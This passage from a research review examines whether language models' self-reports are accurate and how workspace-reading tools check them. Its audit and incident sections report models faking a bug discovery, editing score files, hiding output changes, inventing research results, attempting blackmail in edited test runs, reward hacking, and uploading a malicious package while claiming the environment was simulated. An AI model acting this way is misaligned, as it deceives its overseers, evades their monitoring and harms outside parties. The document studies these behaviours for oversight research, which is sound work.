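A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the learned ones. The reports are informative on average, but a user who relied on a single reported weight would often be misled. Some of the shortfall may be measurement error, since 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights. The highest such correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80. The models had no practice at reporting before this test, and training them on the task raises the correlation.

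The random weights make the result hard to explain by common sense. Most people like high ceilings, but Macbeth was as likely to dislike them, and the original models' guesses were nearly useless. Common sense could explain the last row of the table, however. When a model chooses a cereal for Jean Valjean without special training, its weights probably reflect ordinary opinions about cereal, which it could report fairly accurately without knowing anything about its own decision.

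The study leaves open whether the reports are grounded. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training on Macbeth's choices might have separately produced a tendency to choose high ceilings and a tendency to say that high ceilings matter. The report would then be accurate, but changing how much weight the running model gives to ceiling height wouldn't change it. If researchers could find and reverse the representation that makes the model prefer high ceilings, they could settle the question, because a grounded report should reverse as well. Plunkett and colleagues worked only from the models' outputs and take no position on whether the models introspect.

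### Passing the test from the prompt alone

Singh and colleagues looked for simpler explanations of results on two other kinds of test. One is *biofeedback*, named after a technique in which people see live readings of their brain activity or heart rate and learn to control them. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) adapted it for language models. They gave a model sentences about everyday conduct, some describing wrongdoing, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. They measured the model's activation along a chosen direction for each sentence and labelled the sentence by whether the reading was high or low. The model then saw labelled examples in its prompt and had to label a new sentence.

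The labels came from the model's activations, but success in one version doesn't show that the model could monitor those activations. The direction in that version came from a probe trained to detect wrongdoing, so the model could have noticed that the examples were sorted by morality and continued the pattern.

To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels at random before training the probe. The new probe still measured a definite direction in the activations, but that direction no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell to nearly what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

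Another version of the test used the directions along which activations vary most. For this version, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer processes them. The classifier predicted the labels about as well as the models did.

They found the same weakness in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), which used prompts that contradict a known fact, such as one presenting Rome as the capital of France. The models had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly their own activations favoured each of the two answers. On Llama 3 70B, a classifier given only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome", and so no information about the conflict, scored 50% and 55% for the two answers, while the model itself scored 46% and 54%. On Gemma 3 27B, the classifier scored 57% and 50%, and the model 48% and 42%. Even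 without this comparison, the models' scores would not suggest much self-knowledge, because always guessing the most common level would have scored 42% for one answer and 57% for the other.

Singh and colleagues express their requirement using *mutual information*, written *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a prompt *t*, the internal states *h*(*t*) that it produces and a label *y*, a good test needs

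*I*(*t*; *y*) low and *I*(*h*(*t*); *y*) high.

If this requirement is taken literally, no test on an undisturbed model can meet it. The prompt and the fixed weights together determine the activations, so anything the activations reveal is already implicit in the prompt. Pimentel and colleagues made a similar point about probes in 2020 and concluded that what matters is how easily information can be extracted. If the requirement is read as being about ease of extraction, it is sensible and comes close to the privileged access that Song, Lederman and colleagues demand.

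The shuffled labels show that moral content explained the original success, but models may still be able to report their own states. According to Gurnee and colleagues, most of what a model represents lies outside its workspace. A direction fitted to random labels has no name and plays no particular part in the model's reasoning, so a model probably couldn't report it even if it could report its workspace contents well. A fairer test would use a state that the model reasons with but a simple classifier can't predict from the prompt.

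#### Telling an injection from a suggestion

Concept injection meets even a literal reading of the requirement, because the injected vector isn't in the prompt. Singh and colleagues therefore asked whether models can tell an injection from something odd in the text. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they injected nothing and used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a topic and that everything it wanted to say related to that topic.

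When Singh and colleagues offered only "injection" and "nothing" as choices, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B often classed trials with manipulated text as injections. When the researchers added "manipulated text" as a third choice, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported any interference. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders can't edit those models' activations.

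The mistake partly resembles the "elephant" case, in which a concept active in Sonnet 4.5's workspace was also reported as an injected one. In that case, however, the researchers wrote the claim that a concept had been injected, and the model supplied only the word. A prompt about obsession presumably makes a topic unusually active, so a model that reports an intrusive topic may identify the topic correctly but be wrong about where it came from. For most uses of self-reports, the topic matters more than its source.

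Models did poorly at the task of locating an injection when the concept appeared as an ordinary word rather than being injected, which is evidence against a general sensitivity to odd input. So at least some models respond differently to an injection and a strange word, even if they can't label the difference when asked.

The critique doesn't cover the experiments on self-prediction and decision weights, which already include a version of its main control. In *Looking Inward*, the second model is an outsider with the same prompts and records. In the decision study, the original model sees the same question about Macbeth and can't guess the weights. The prompt alone therefore doesn't explain either result. Singh and colleagues raise a stronger objection that still applies to both, which is that accurate answers can't show whether a separate monitoring process produced them. They suggest looking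 for a process with its own circuits and its own characteristic errors, such as correct answers paired with badly judged confidence.

### Rating a mood from 0 to 9

Psychologists have asked people to rate their moods on numeric scales for nearly a century. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, asked whether the same method works on language models. In the first version of the study they concluded that it does, but in the latest, retitled *Don't Ask*, they warn against relying on it.

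In the first version, Llama 3.2 3B held 40 conversations of ten turns on everyday subjects such as meal planning, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. At each turn, the researchers took a copy of the conversation so far and asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsiveness from 0 to 9. It gave nearly the same digit every time. They therefore computed an average from the probability *P*(*i*) that the model gave to each digit *i*:

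rating = 0·*P*(0) + 1·*P*(1) + … + 9·*P*(9)

A model that is equally likely to answer 7 or 8 gets a rating of 7.5, even though it can write only one of those numbers.

The researchers built a probe for each mood by having the model answer neutral questions under system prompts that told it to be, for example, happy or sad, and taking the difference between its average activations under the two prompts. They took the probe readings from the model's last reply before the rating question. The rank correlations between ratings and readings were 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for wellbeing, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. Steering the model along a probe's direction also changed the matching rating as expected. The researchers concluded that ratings could be a practical way to track a model's internal states.

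The latest version covers eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, with 100 conversations each. It compares each rating with the probe's reading at three points: during the reply before the question, at the start of the answer to the question, and at the start of the model's next reply in the original conversation, where nobody asked for a rating. The table gives the average change in the rating, in standard deviations, when the probe's reading rises by one standard deviation.

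| Mood | Before the question | After the question | Next reply, no question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Across all models and moods, a probe reading taken before the question explains 1% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and a reading taken after it explains 8.4%. So the state the rating tracks mostly appears after the question is asked, and even then the link is weak for focus and impulsivity.

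Asking for a rating changes the state a great deal, typically moving the probe reading about three standard deviations from its value in the undisturbed conversation. Asking how long or how formal the last response had been moved the reading by a similar amount and, on average, in the same direction. Asking how the model had felt while writing its last response did not help much, as those ratings still had an association of at most 0.11 with the probe reading from that response.

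#### Why the two versions disagree

The steering results are the easiest to reconcile. The first version didn't separate the effect of steering during the conversation from the effect of steering during the question and answer, but the latest version does for Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows the difference in rating, on the ten-point scale, between steering towards the low end and the high end of each mood.

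| Mood | Steering throughout | Only before the question | Only from the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering only the last reply before the question moved the probe reading there by 9 to 16 times its normal spread, yet the rating hardly changed. The original causal finding therefore stands, but it shows that a rating depends on the model's state while it answers, which may have little to do with its state during the conversation.

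Even that dependence isn't always specific to the probe's direction. In the 3B model, steering along that direction changed the ratings for three of the moods more than steering along any of 20 random directions did, but this wasn't true for wellbeing. In the 1B model, it was true only for wellbeing.

The correlations are harder to reconcile, because the researchers also read the probe before the question in the first version. In the latest version, they remove trends over the conversation, because two quantities that both drift upwards will correlate even if neither affects the other. But the first version reported correlations of 0.26 to 0.65 across conversations at the first turn, before any drift could have built up. The researchers also changed the conversations and now build probes that give less weight to activation coordinates that vary a lot, so that a few of these can't dominate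 the reading.

For the same 3B model, the interest probe's reading rises over a conversation in the first version and falls in the latest, while the model's interest rating rises in both. The latest version doesn't explain why the results differ. The four moods rank in the same order, from interest down to focus, in the first version's correlations and the latest version's after-question results, but that could be a coincidence. Running the new probes on the original 40 conversations would show whether the probes or the conversations caused the discrepancy. Until then, the latest version deserves more weight because it covers more models and conversations and separates the state before the question from the state after it.

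#### What a rating seems to measure

The latest version also casts doubt on whether each rating describes the mood it is meant to measure. A rating was most strongly associated with its matching probe in only 9 of 32 cases, where chance would give 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe and 0.03 with the focus probe.

It is also unclear whether the ratings are about the model. Martorell and Bianchi also asked the models how happy, interested, focused or impulsive "the assistant" and "the user" seemed. The models' ratings of themselves were linked to their ratings of the assistant (0.31 to 0.44) and almost as closely to their ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38). Ratings based on a general impression of the conversation would produce this pattern.

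The weak results may be partly due to the probes. The probes pass several sensible checks; for example, when the researchers steered a model along a probe's direction, another model usually judged the text to be happier, more focused and so on. But the probes come from responses in which a model had been told to act out a mood, so they may measure tone of voice more than any lasting state. A poor match between a rating and such a probe means that the rating hasn't been validated as a measure of mood, but doesn't prove that it is a confabulation.

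Confidence may be a better subject for numeric reports than happiness. Kumaran and colleagues (2026), cited by Martorell and Bianchi, found that a model's stated confidence draws on a representation that forms while it answers and persists until someone asks for it. A model has some use for an estimate of whether it is right while answering a question, but it is less clear how a small chat model would use an estimate of its own happiness during a conversation.

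### Reasons a model doesn't mention

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and researchers can check this as another kind of self-report. In a typical test, they add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones. Plunkett and colleagues observe that such tests measure what a model volunteers, while their own experiments measure what it can report when asked. A low rate shows that the written reasoning is incomplete, but not whether the model lacked access to the hint's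 influence or had access and left it out.

Asking a model directly also has limits, because its answers may not match its behaviour. For example, a model could submit malicious code to someone else's software project in the middle of a long task, yet say in a separate conversation that such an attack would be harmful.

That answer would be a sound moral judgement and could be sincere, but it would be a poor predictor of what the model does. Martorell and Bianchi cite a finding by Kocielnik and colleagues (2026) that the ability of self-reports to predict behaviour depends on whether researchers obtain both in the same context. A question put to a model in a separate conversation may bring up considerations that have little effect on its behaviour in the middle of a long task.

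### Reports of experience

Some models will also describe what it is like to be them, but there is no agreed measure to check these descriptions against. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues instead tested what the descriptions depend on. When they removed J-space contents, the model's descriptions of its own experience stayed coherent but became flat and mechanical. The same happened to its descriptions of other people's experience.

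The first of these results shows that the model's rich description depends on the J-space contents, because the model no longer produces the same description without them. That rules out the simple view that the model recites a paragraph about its inner life that it learned in training, regardless of what happens in the workspace.

The flattening doesn't show that the rich description was true. If the model has experiences and reads them off its workspace, removing the workspace's contents should flatten its account. But the account should flatten just as much if the model has no experiences and composes it from what it has learned about how people describe their feelings, because that also requires active concepts. The result is equally likely on both views, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

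The descriptions of other people make the second view plausible. When a model describes a stranger's grief, it must be using general knowledge about grief, since it can't read the stranger's experience from its own activations. It evidently needs the J-space to do this vividly, and it could produce a vivid description of itself in the same way. Heavy ablation also ruined Sonnet 4.5's sonnets and summaries while leaving its text fluent, so we should expect any writing that draws on unstated ideas to become less rich.

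Reading the workspace directly has the same difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply. As it counted, the lens showed words such as "thoughts", "claude" and "consciousness". The instruction had clearly made the concept of consciousness available to the model for reasoning and report, much as reading an article about consciousness would bring the concept to a person's mind. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish this availability, called *access consciousness*, from subjective experience, and take no position on how the two are related.

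Emotion probes have a similar problem. Martorell and Bianchi describe work by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) showing that these probes respond to the emotions of any character in a text, not only to the model's own. If a sadness probe activates while a model says it is sad, the model may be representing the sadness of the character it is writing.

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt prompted models from several companies to keep attending to their own processing, which reliably led the models to claim experiences. In a Llama model, suppressing features associated with deception and role-play made these claims much more frequent, and amplifying the features made them rare. If the features really control honesty, the result suggests that the model is performing when it denies having experiences.

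There are other explanations, though. Post-training teaches many models to deny having inner states, and an edit that weakens this habit can make them claim such states more often without making the claims true. For instance, removing the refusal direction from Gemma made it report injected thoughts more often, whether or not one had been injected. Researchers could count Gemma's false alarms because they knew when they had injected a thought, but they have no comparable record of when a model is having an experience. Kaiser and Enderby (2026) trained classifiers on models' activations to look for signs of dishonesty, and found no clear evidence that models are being untruthful when they deny being sentient. But an honest model could still be mistaken, whether it claims or denies sentience.

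A more informative ablation would look for representations that affect only the model's descriptions of itself. If removing them made those descriptions flat but left its descriptions of other people vivid, the self-descriptions would have their own source. Researchers could then change that source and see whether particular claims changed with it, as they did with "Soccer" and "Rugby". If the claims did change, that would show that the reports are grounded in some state specific to the model, but not whether the model feels anything in that state.

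## What models hold in the workspace and do not say

A model may leave out something its activations contain because it had no way to report it, as with Bogdan and Lindsey's unused copies of facts. That explanation is less likely when the J-lens shows the content, because the model was then ready to put it into words.

### An objection that stays out of the text

Gurnee and colleagues looked for unspoken workspace contents by making Sonnet 4.5 act against its stated preferences. They first asked it to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. When it clearly preferred one outcome, they began its answer with the other choice and let the model write the rest.

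Just after "Option A" or "Option B", the word "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the lens reading. It was much weaker in the base model and in three control conditions:

- The opening picked the option that the model preferred.
- The opening got someone else's preference wrong, for example by having a cost-of-living campaigner choose dearer food.
- The opening stated a factual error, such as the wrong capital city.

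Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected. In 11% it ended its turn, and in the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. A tendency to go along with any opening doesn't explain this, because after the factual errors and the misstatements of other people's preferences, Sonnet 4.5 argued for the wrong answer only 3% of the time. In nearly every other case it corrected itself or stopped.

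The researchers used only pairs on which the model had already stated a preference, so it could clearly report that preference when asked. It is less clear whether "BUT" at that point is an objection the model holds back or the start of a concession. The lens responds to words that may come later, and someone arguing for cheap food might well add "but animal welfare matters too". However, a concession would be just as natural after the option the model preferred, and "BUT" was weak there, which favours the objection reading.

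Whether the model's argument is candid depends on how the reader understands it. A student who defends an assigned position in a debate isn't lying, but someone who saw only the model's finished text would take the argument for the model's own opinion. A follow-up question might correct that impression. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 about a word he had planted in its response, it tended to disown the word, and Sonnet 4.5 might disown the planted choice in the same way.

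The lens also picks up comments that nobody asked the model to make. When Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 characters, such as a cynic or a demon, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high at the token that opens its turn, but not when it played its usual self. In another test, the model copied out a sentence while told not to think about some concept, and the concept nearly always appeared in its J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93% of these trials and "damn" on 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the instruction alone might bring up these words, so they don't necessarily show that the model notices its own lapse. The model rarely managed to suppress the concept, which left few successes to compare with the failures.

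### What the lens showed during safety audits

Omissions matter more when a model is doing something it shouldn't. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to transcripts of four cases from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In each case, suspicious words appeared in the lens's output where nothing in the nearby text overtly suggested deception.

| What the model did | What the lens showed |
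|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery | "panic" at the comma where it changed course, then "fake" on the verb "add" |
| Edited a score file instead of improving the system it was meant to improve | "manipulation" as it typed false values, and "realistic" in the sentence where it decided on the edit |
| Replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value and didn't mention it | "hiding" before the output arrived, and "secret" just after |
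| Had a second AI agent approve its action, then used the approval as if a person had given it | "fake" and "fraud" as it wrote the message, and "unsafe" as it acted |

In the first case, "fake" appeared in the lens reading before the model had written any word connected with deception. It stayed active while the model wavered between the fabrication and another honest attempt. Someone who read the full transcript would also have learned about the plan, but not someone who read only the claim to have found a bug.

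The third case shows that a suspicious word can have an innocent source. The system prompt had described tool calls as private, and Gurnee and colleagues attribute "hiding" to that description because the word appeared before the model had anything to hide. "Secret" might partly have the same origin. The model did leave out the substitution, but these words are weak evidence of why it did so.

In another audit, the lens suggested a motive that Opus 4.5's text concealed. An automated auditor told the model to look up whatever it was curious about, and the model searched for recent interpretability research. The auditor returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Opus 4.5 didn't mention these allegations and instead described research progress it had made up.

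While the model read the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", so the model had apparently taken them for a *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions or false information in material a model reads. From the transcript alone, it would look as if the model was covering up bad news about its developer. When the user asked whether it had seen the results, the lens showed "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure". The model's answer was still not candid, because it could have said that the results looked fake, and inventing others was worse than staying silent. To prevent this, a developer would have to fix the model's response to suspected attacks rather than a habit of protecting Anthropic. Nanda, who would not have thought of a prompt injection on first reading the transcript, thinks the case strongly supports using the lens to generate hypotheses.

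Researchers picked out all these cases, mostly after they knew what the model had done. A transcript of 1,000 tokens, read at 25 layers with ten words each, yields 250,000 words, and a few sinister ones would probably turn up by chance or because the topic called for them. The cases show that the lens can reveal an unspoken assessment. To estimate how often "fake" means that a model is faking something, researchers would also need to count how often the word appears in honest work.

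### Removing the suspicion of a test

The blackmail test goes further than the audit cases because the researchers also changed the concepts they found in the workspace. In this scenario, from earlier safety research, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. Emails in its inbox reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down the same day. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal", then "threat" and "survival". The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

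Gurnee and colleagues ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. In 71% of the runs, the model's written reasoning described the situation as a test, and it never attempted blackmail. They then removed the J-lens directions for 28 tokens related to artificiality, including "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation", at every position in the workspace layers.

| | Unedited | Test-related directions removed |
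|---|---|---|
| Reasoning says that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts at blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In the large majority of edited runs, the model still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation. Its suspicion that it was being tested therefore seems to be only one of the causes of its good behaviour.

All 30 unedited runs of a version start from the same prompt, so the model's activations while reading it are the same in each. If "fake" was active while the model read the prompt, it was active both in the runs that later mentioned a test and in those that didn't. In the 29% of runs that didn't mention a test, the model therefore appears to have had a reportable suspicion that it left out.

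#### Did the edit only remove words?

Nanda doubts that the edit shows as much as it seems to. Removing the direction for "scenario" makes a model less likely to say "scenario", and banning such words from the output might also have sharply reduced the number of runs that mention a test. What a model writes affects what it does next, because it reads its own reasoning back. If the edit keeps it from writing "this is clearly a test", it loses a reason to behave well that the sentence would have given it.

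The objection leaves little reason to treat the fall from 71% to 3% as evidence about silent thought, since the edit would produce much of that fall by construction. It weakens the blackmail result less. Nanda still expects a real effect there, because unedited runs in which the model didn't mention a test also contained no blackmail.

The published percentages allow a rough check. About 52 unedited runs didn't mention a test, and about 175 edited ones didn't. If all 13 blackmail attempts came from those 175, the rate among them was 7.4%. If silence about the test were enough to produce that rate, one would expect about four attempts in the 52 unedited runs, and the chance of seeing none would be

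(1 − 0.074)⁵² ≈ 0.02

So silence probably isn't the whole explanation. But the 52 runs aren't a random sample, because they may include many in which the model refused on principle before it had any reason to mention a test. Banning the words from the model's output while leaving its activations alone would give more convincing evidence. If the model still never attempted blackmail, the effect of the original edit would have to come from something other than the missing words. Removing 28 unrelated directions would also show whether any edit of that size makes the model behave worse.

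Evaluators already have reason not to rely on what models volunteer about being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs of one evaluation. When the institute asked it to distinguish this kind of test material from real use in paired comparisons, it was right 95% of the time. A model that can tell the difference when asked may not have noticed it unprompted. Still, the institute says it can't be confident that good results reflect how the model would behave in real use, partly because a model may recognise a test and act on that without saying so.

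### Two models with planted flaws

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on two model organisms, which are models whose developers planted a flaw in them. The developers therefore know what these models are hiding, which nobody knows for certain in an ordinary audit.

The first model, built by MacDiarmid and colleagues, learned *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. They first trained it on invented documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks. It then learned to cheat while being trained with rewards on real coding tasks. Later safety training made it behave well in chat but not in long coding tasks.

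Gurnee and colleagues gave copies from each of these stages 40 ordinary coding requests. In one, a user asks for a function that checks credit-card numbers, with no test to cheat on. The researchers made the reply begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked in the lens's top ten. The flawed copies showed many of these words, and a clean baseline showed almost none. No copy showed them on prompts unrelated to code.

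The second model, built by Marks and colleagues, believes that *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes. It caters to these biases and conceals this aim. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words in the lens, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline model without the hidden aim, and the older logit lens found neither word in the model with that aim.

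#### Why this is not a confession

An admission specifies who did what. "I added chocolate because I think the scoring system likes it" is a claim that someone can check, but the words "reward" and "bias" alone are not. A model trained to remove bias from reward models might show the same two words as a model that exploits that bias. As far as the lens can measure, the J-space carries little information about who does what to whom, so a reader can't use it to distinguish the two models.

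The words also don't show which answers the hidden aim affects. They appear before a banana bread recipe, but also before an arithmetic answer, where there is no recipe to add chocolate to. They are useful for deciding which model to investigate, but much less useful for deciding which of its answers to distrust.

At the earliest stage, suspicious words such as "trick" and "fraud" in the first model may have shown what it had recently read about, not what it meant to do. They were already common after it had read the documents about cheating, before the training in which it learned to cheat. Later training strengthened them, and safety training partly weakened them. Nanda has a similar worry about the second model, because training on a narrow subject can leave a model thinking about that subject all the time. Models that acquire a bad aim in ordinary training might show weaker signs of it,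 or none.

Both tests were also easier than a real search, since the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to pick out "reward" and "bias" from a list that also contained "assistant", "chat" and "prompt". Nanda still finds the second result impressive, because many researchers had needed a while to discover this model's aim.

### What other audits have found since July 2026

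Anthropic's later audits mostly use natural-language autoencoders, whose descriptions can express more than a list of words. For Opus 5, an AI investigator compared these descriptions with what the model wrote. In one expense-checking task, the model found that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and point out the overlap. According to Anthropic, the autoencoder's description of the same tokens included "the grader likely won't care", although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned a grader. The final answer gave the double-counted total and did not point out the overlap.

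Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a plainer falsehood. The model had written two strategies for the computer player in a browser game and claimed that one "wins decisively" in its runs, though it had no means of running code. As it made the claim, the autoencoder described the model as having "never actually ran it in the session". In the elephant poem, by contrast, nothing suggested that Gemini registered its claim to have read its work aloud as false. Anthropic also reports that Mythos sometimes described its inner states while the autoencoder indicated that the model was treating the description as a rehearsed performance.

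These findings come from heavily selected transcripts. In both audits, the investigator was instructed to find mismatches, looked mainly at transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, and read activations from early versions of the models. Autoencoders can also invent details, and because they read the whole activation, they can describe contents that the model has no way to report, as Viswanath found with Llama. An autoencoder that detects a fabrication shows a mismatch with the text, but a J-lens reading is stronger evidence that the model could have admitted the fabrication.

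#### A model that kept calling the internet a simulation

The most consequential case so far comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had provided it. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated.

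Anthropic had at first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed this. It now thinks that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude said. Some of the reasons for the change come from behaviour:

- Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly said so for about 1% of its actions.
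- When researchers paused the transcript and asked about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. When they described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, it did so 27% of the time.

The effect of privacy is the finding most directly relevant to candour, because the model had the same access to its situation in both conditions and only the supposed audience changed. The effect isn't large, and a promise of privacy may prompt insincere admissions as well as sincere ones. But something other than the evidence shaped at least one of the two sets of answers.

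The model's activations provide weak evidence for the same conclusion. In its reasoning for 234 actions, the model called the environment simulated, but for 44 of these an autoencoder description indicated that it was real. The template lens showed words of doubt, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described a simulation, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and offers an innocent explanation for some of the descriptions. For example, "Building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text, in which the model was arguing that it could continue.

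### How good a check is the lens?

The J-lens is especially useful for checking self-reports because it doesn't require the model to report anything. Once researchers have computed the average Jacobian for a model, each reading takes only one matrix multiplication per layer, and people can read the result without training another model to explain it.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough, since it could miss well-practised misbehaviour or a plan whose central idea takes several tokens to name. At some positions and layers, the top words make no sense, and they don't know whether these are noise, concepts with no one-word name or real contents that people fail to recognise. Training can also change what appears in the J-space. A clean reading is much weaker evidence than a suspicious one, because a bad intention can fail to appear in many ways.

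Suspicious readings need testing as well. The best available test is a small one reported by a commenter on Nanda's review, who applied a public lens for Qwen2.5-7B to a model organism that sometimes followed hints without mentioning them. The commenter fixed the criteria for success in advance. On new examples, the lens scored 0.746 at detecting the behaviour. A simple program that only weighed which words occurred in the text scored 0.690, and the lens didn't beat it by the required margin. So it remains unproven, at least for this model and behaviour, that the lens adds much to reading the transcript.

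The commenter also tried the lens on the same questions without the hints, which left no hidden behaviour to find, and kept the old labels. The score fell to 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659). The commenter treats this as chance and as a sign that the lens doesn't detect concealment where there is none. But if guessing scores 0.5, as is usual for such tests, the interval is slightly above chance, and part of the lens's success may come from the questions themselves.

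Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an automated auditing agent. Nanda reports that the lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders, an older tool for extracting features, and in some settings about as well as natural-language autoencoders. But it was much worse at finding reward hacking. The scoring took its correct answers from natural-language autoencoders, so the comparison favours tools that agree with them.

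Reading the workspace can still reveal things that the model's report does not. Opus 4.5's answer about its search gave no hint that it suspected an attack, but a single reading of its workspace gave an auditor a specific idea to test, for example by asking the model whether the results had looked genuine or by giving it real ones. The lens can be useful in this way even if it is unreliable, as long as false leads are easy to rule out.

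In its assessment of the security incidents, Anthropic says it still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But when Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and so nobody could be harmed. A monitor that also had access to the activations could at least have compared them with the model's account. People who use Claude through a chat window can't see its activations, so for now any gain from reading the workspace goes to the developer and to anyone who works with models whose weights are public.

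## Training models to report on themselves

Most people can see only what a model says, so training that made its self-reports reliable would help them more than a tool for reading its activations. But training can improve a model's answers about itself without teaching it anything about itself. Suppose Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to say that it adds by combining a rough total with a separately computed last digit. Its description would become accurate but still wouldn't be grounded, because the model would probably keep giving it even if later training changed how it adds.

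Training like this rewards the right answer, and a model can get there by reading its own state or by learning which answer the trainer expects. Three controls help to separate the two:

- *Change the state but keep the prompt fixed.* A model that has only learned the expected answer will repeat it.
- *Test on states that were not in the training examples.* A model that has memorised which answer goes with which state will fail.
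- *Train a second model to give the same reports about the first.* If it does just as well, the first model's access to itself adds nothing.

In practice a trained model will usually do some of both. Most of the training described below minimises the average of −log *p*(*y* | *q*, *s*), where *y* is the trainer's answer, *q* the question and *s* whatever the model can read of its own state. A model that did this perfectly would match how often each answer was right in training, given that question and that state. By Bayes' rule,

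*p*(*y* | *q*, *s*) ∝ P(*s* | *y*, *q*) · P(*y* | *q*)

The first factor is the evidence from the model's internal state, and the second is how common the answer was in training. Suppose the evidence a model can read from its state is twice as likely to appear when it has a harmful habit as when it has a harmless one. The model should then report a harmful habit with probability 2/3 if half of its training examples were about harmful habits, but with probability 1/3 if only a fifth were, even though its actual habit is the same.

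### Training on injected concepts

Concept injection makes the first two controls easy, since researchers can use the same wording with and without an injection and reserve some concepts for testing. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to say whether a concept had been injected and which one. The first version of the study used DeepSeek 7B and 40 training concepts. The injection covered only the last token of the prompt, so the model had to carry the information into its reply. Before training, the model detected 1.2% of injections and falsely reported one in 6.7% of control trials. The later version covers seven models, with 500 training concepts and 121 new ones for testing.

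In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained two *adapters* for Gemma3-27B. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay unchanged. One adapter learned only to detect injections, and the other also learned to name the injected concept. Some questions required coded replies, such as "east" for an injection and "west" for none, so a habit of saying yes would not have been enough.

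*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a much smaller change to the same model. Macar, Yang and colleagues trained a single *bias vector*, which they added to the model's activations at one layer on every trial, with or without an injection. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on another 100.

| Model and training | Detects injections of new concepts | Names the concept | False alarms after training |
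|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, first version (best strength) | 95%, up from about 1% | 85% | 0 of 60 |
| DeepSeek 7B, later version | 50%, up from 0% | 39% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5%, up from 7.9% | 71% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, bias vector | up 74.7 percentage points | up 54.7 points (detects and names) | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, naming adapter | 100%, up from 37% | 85% | 0% |

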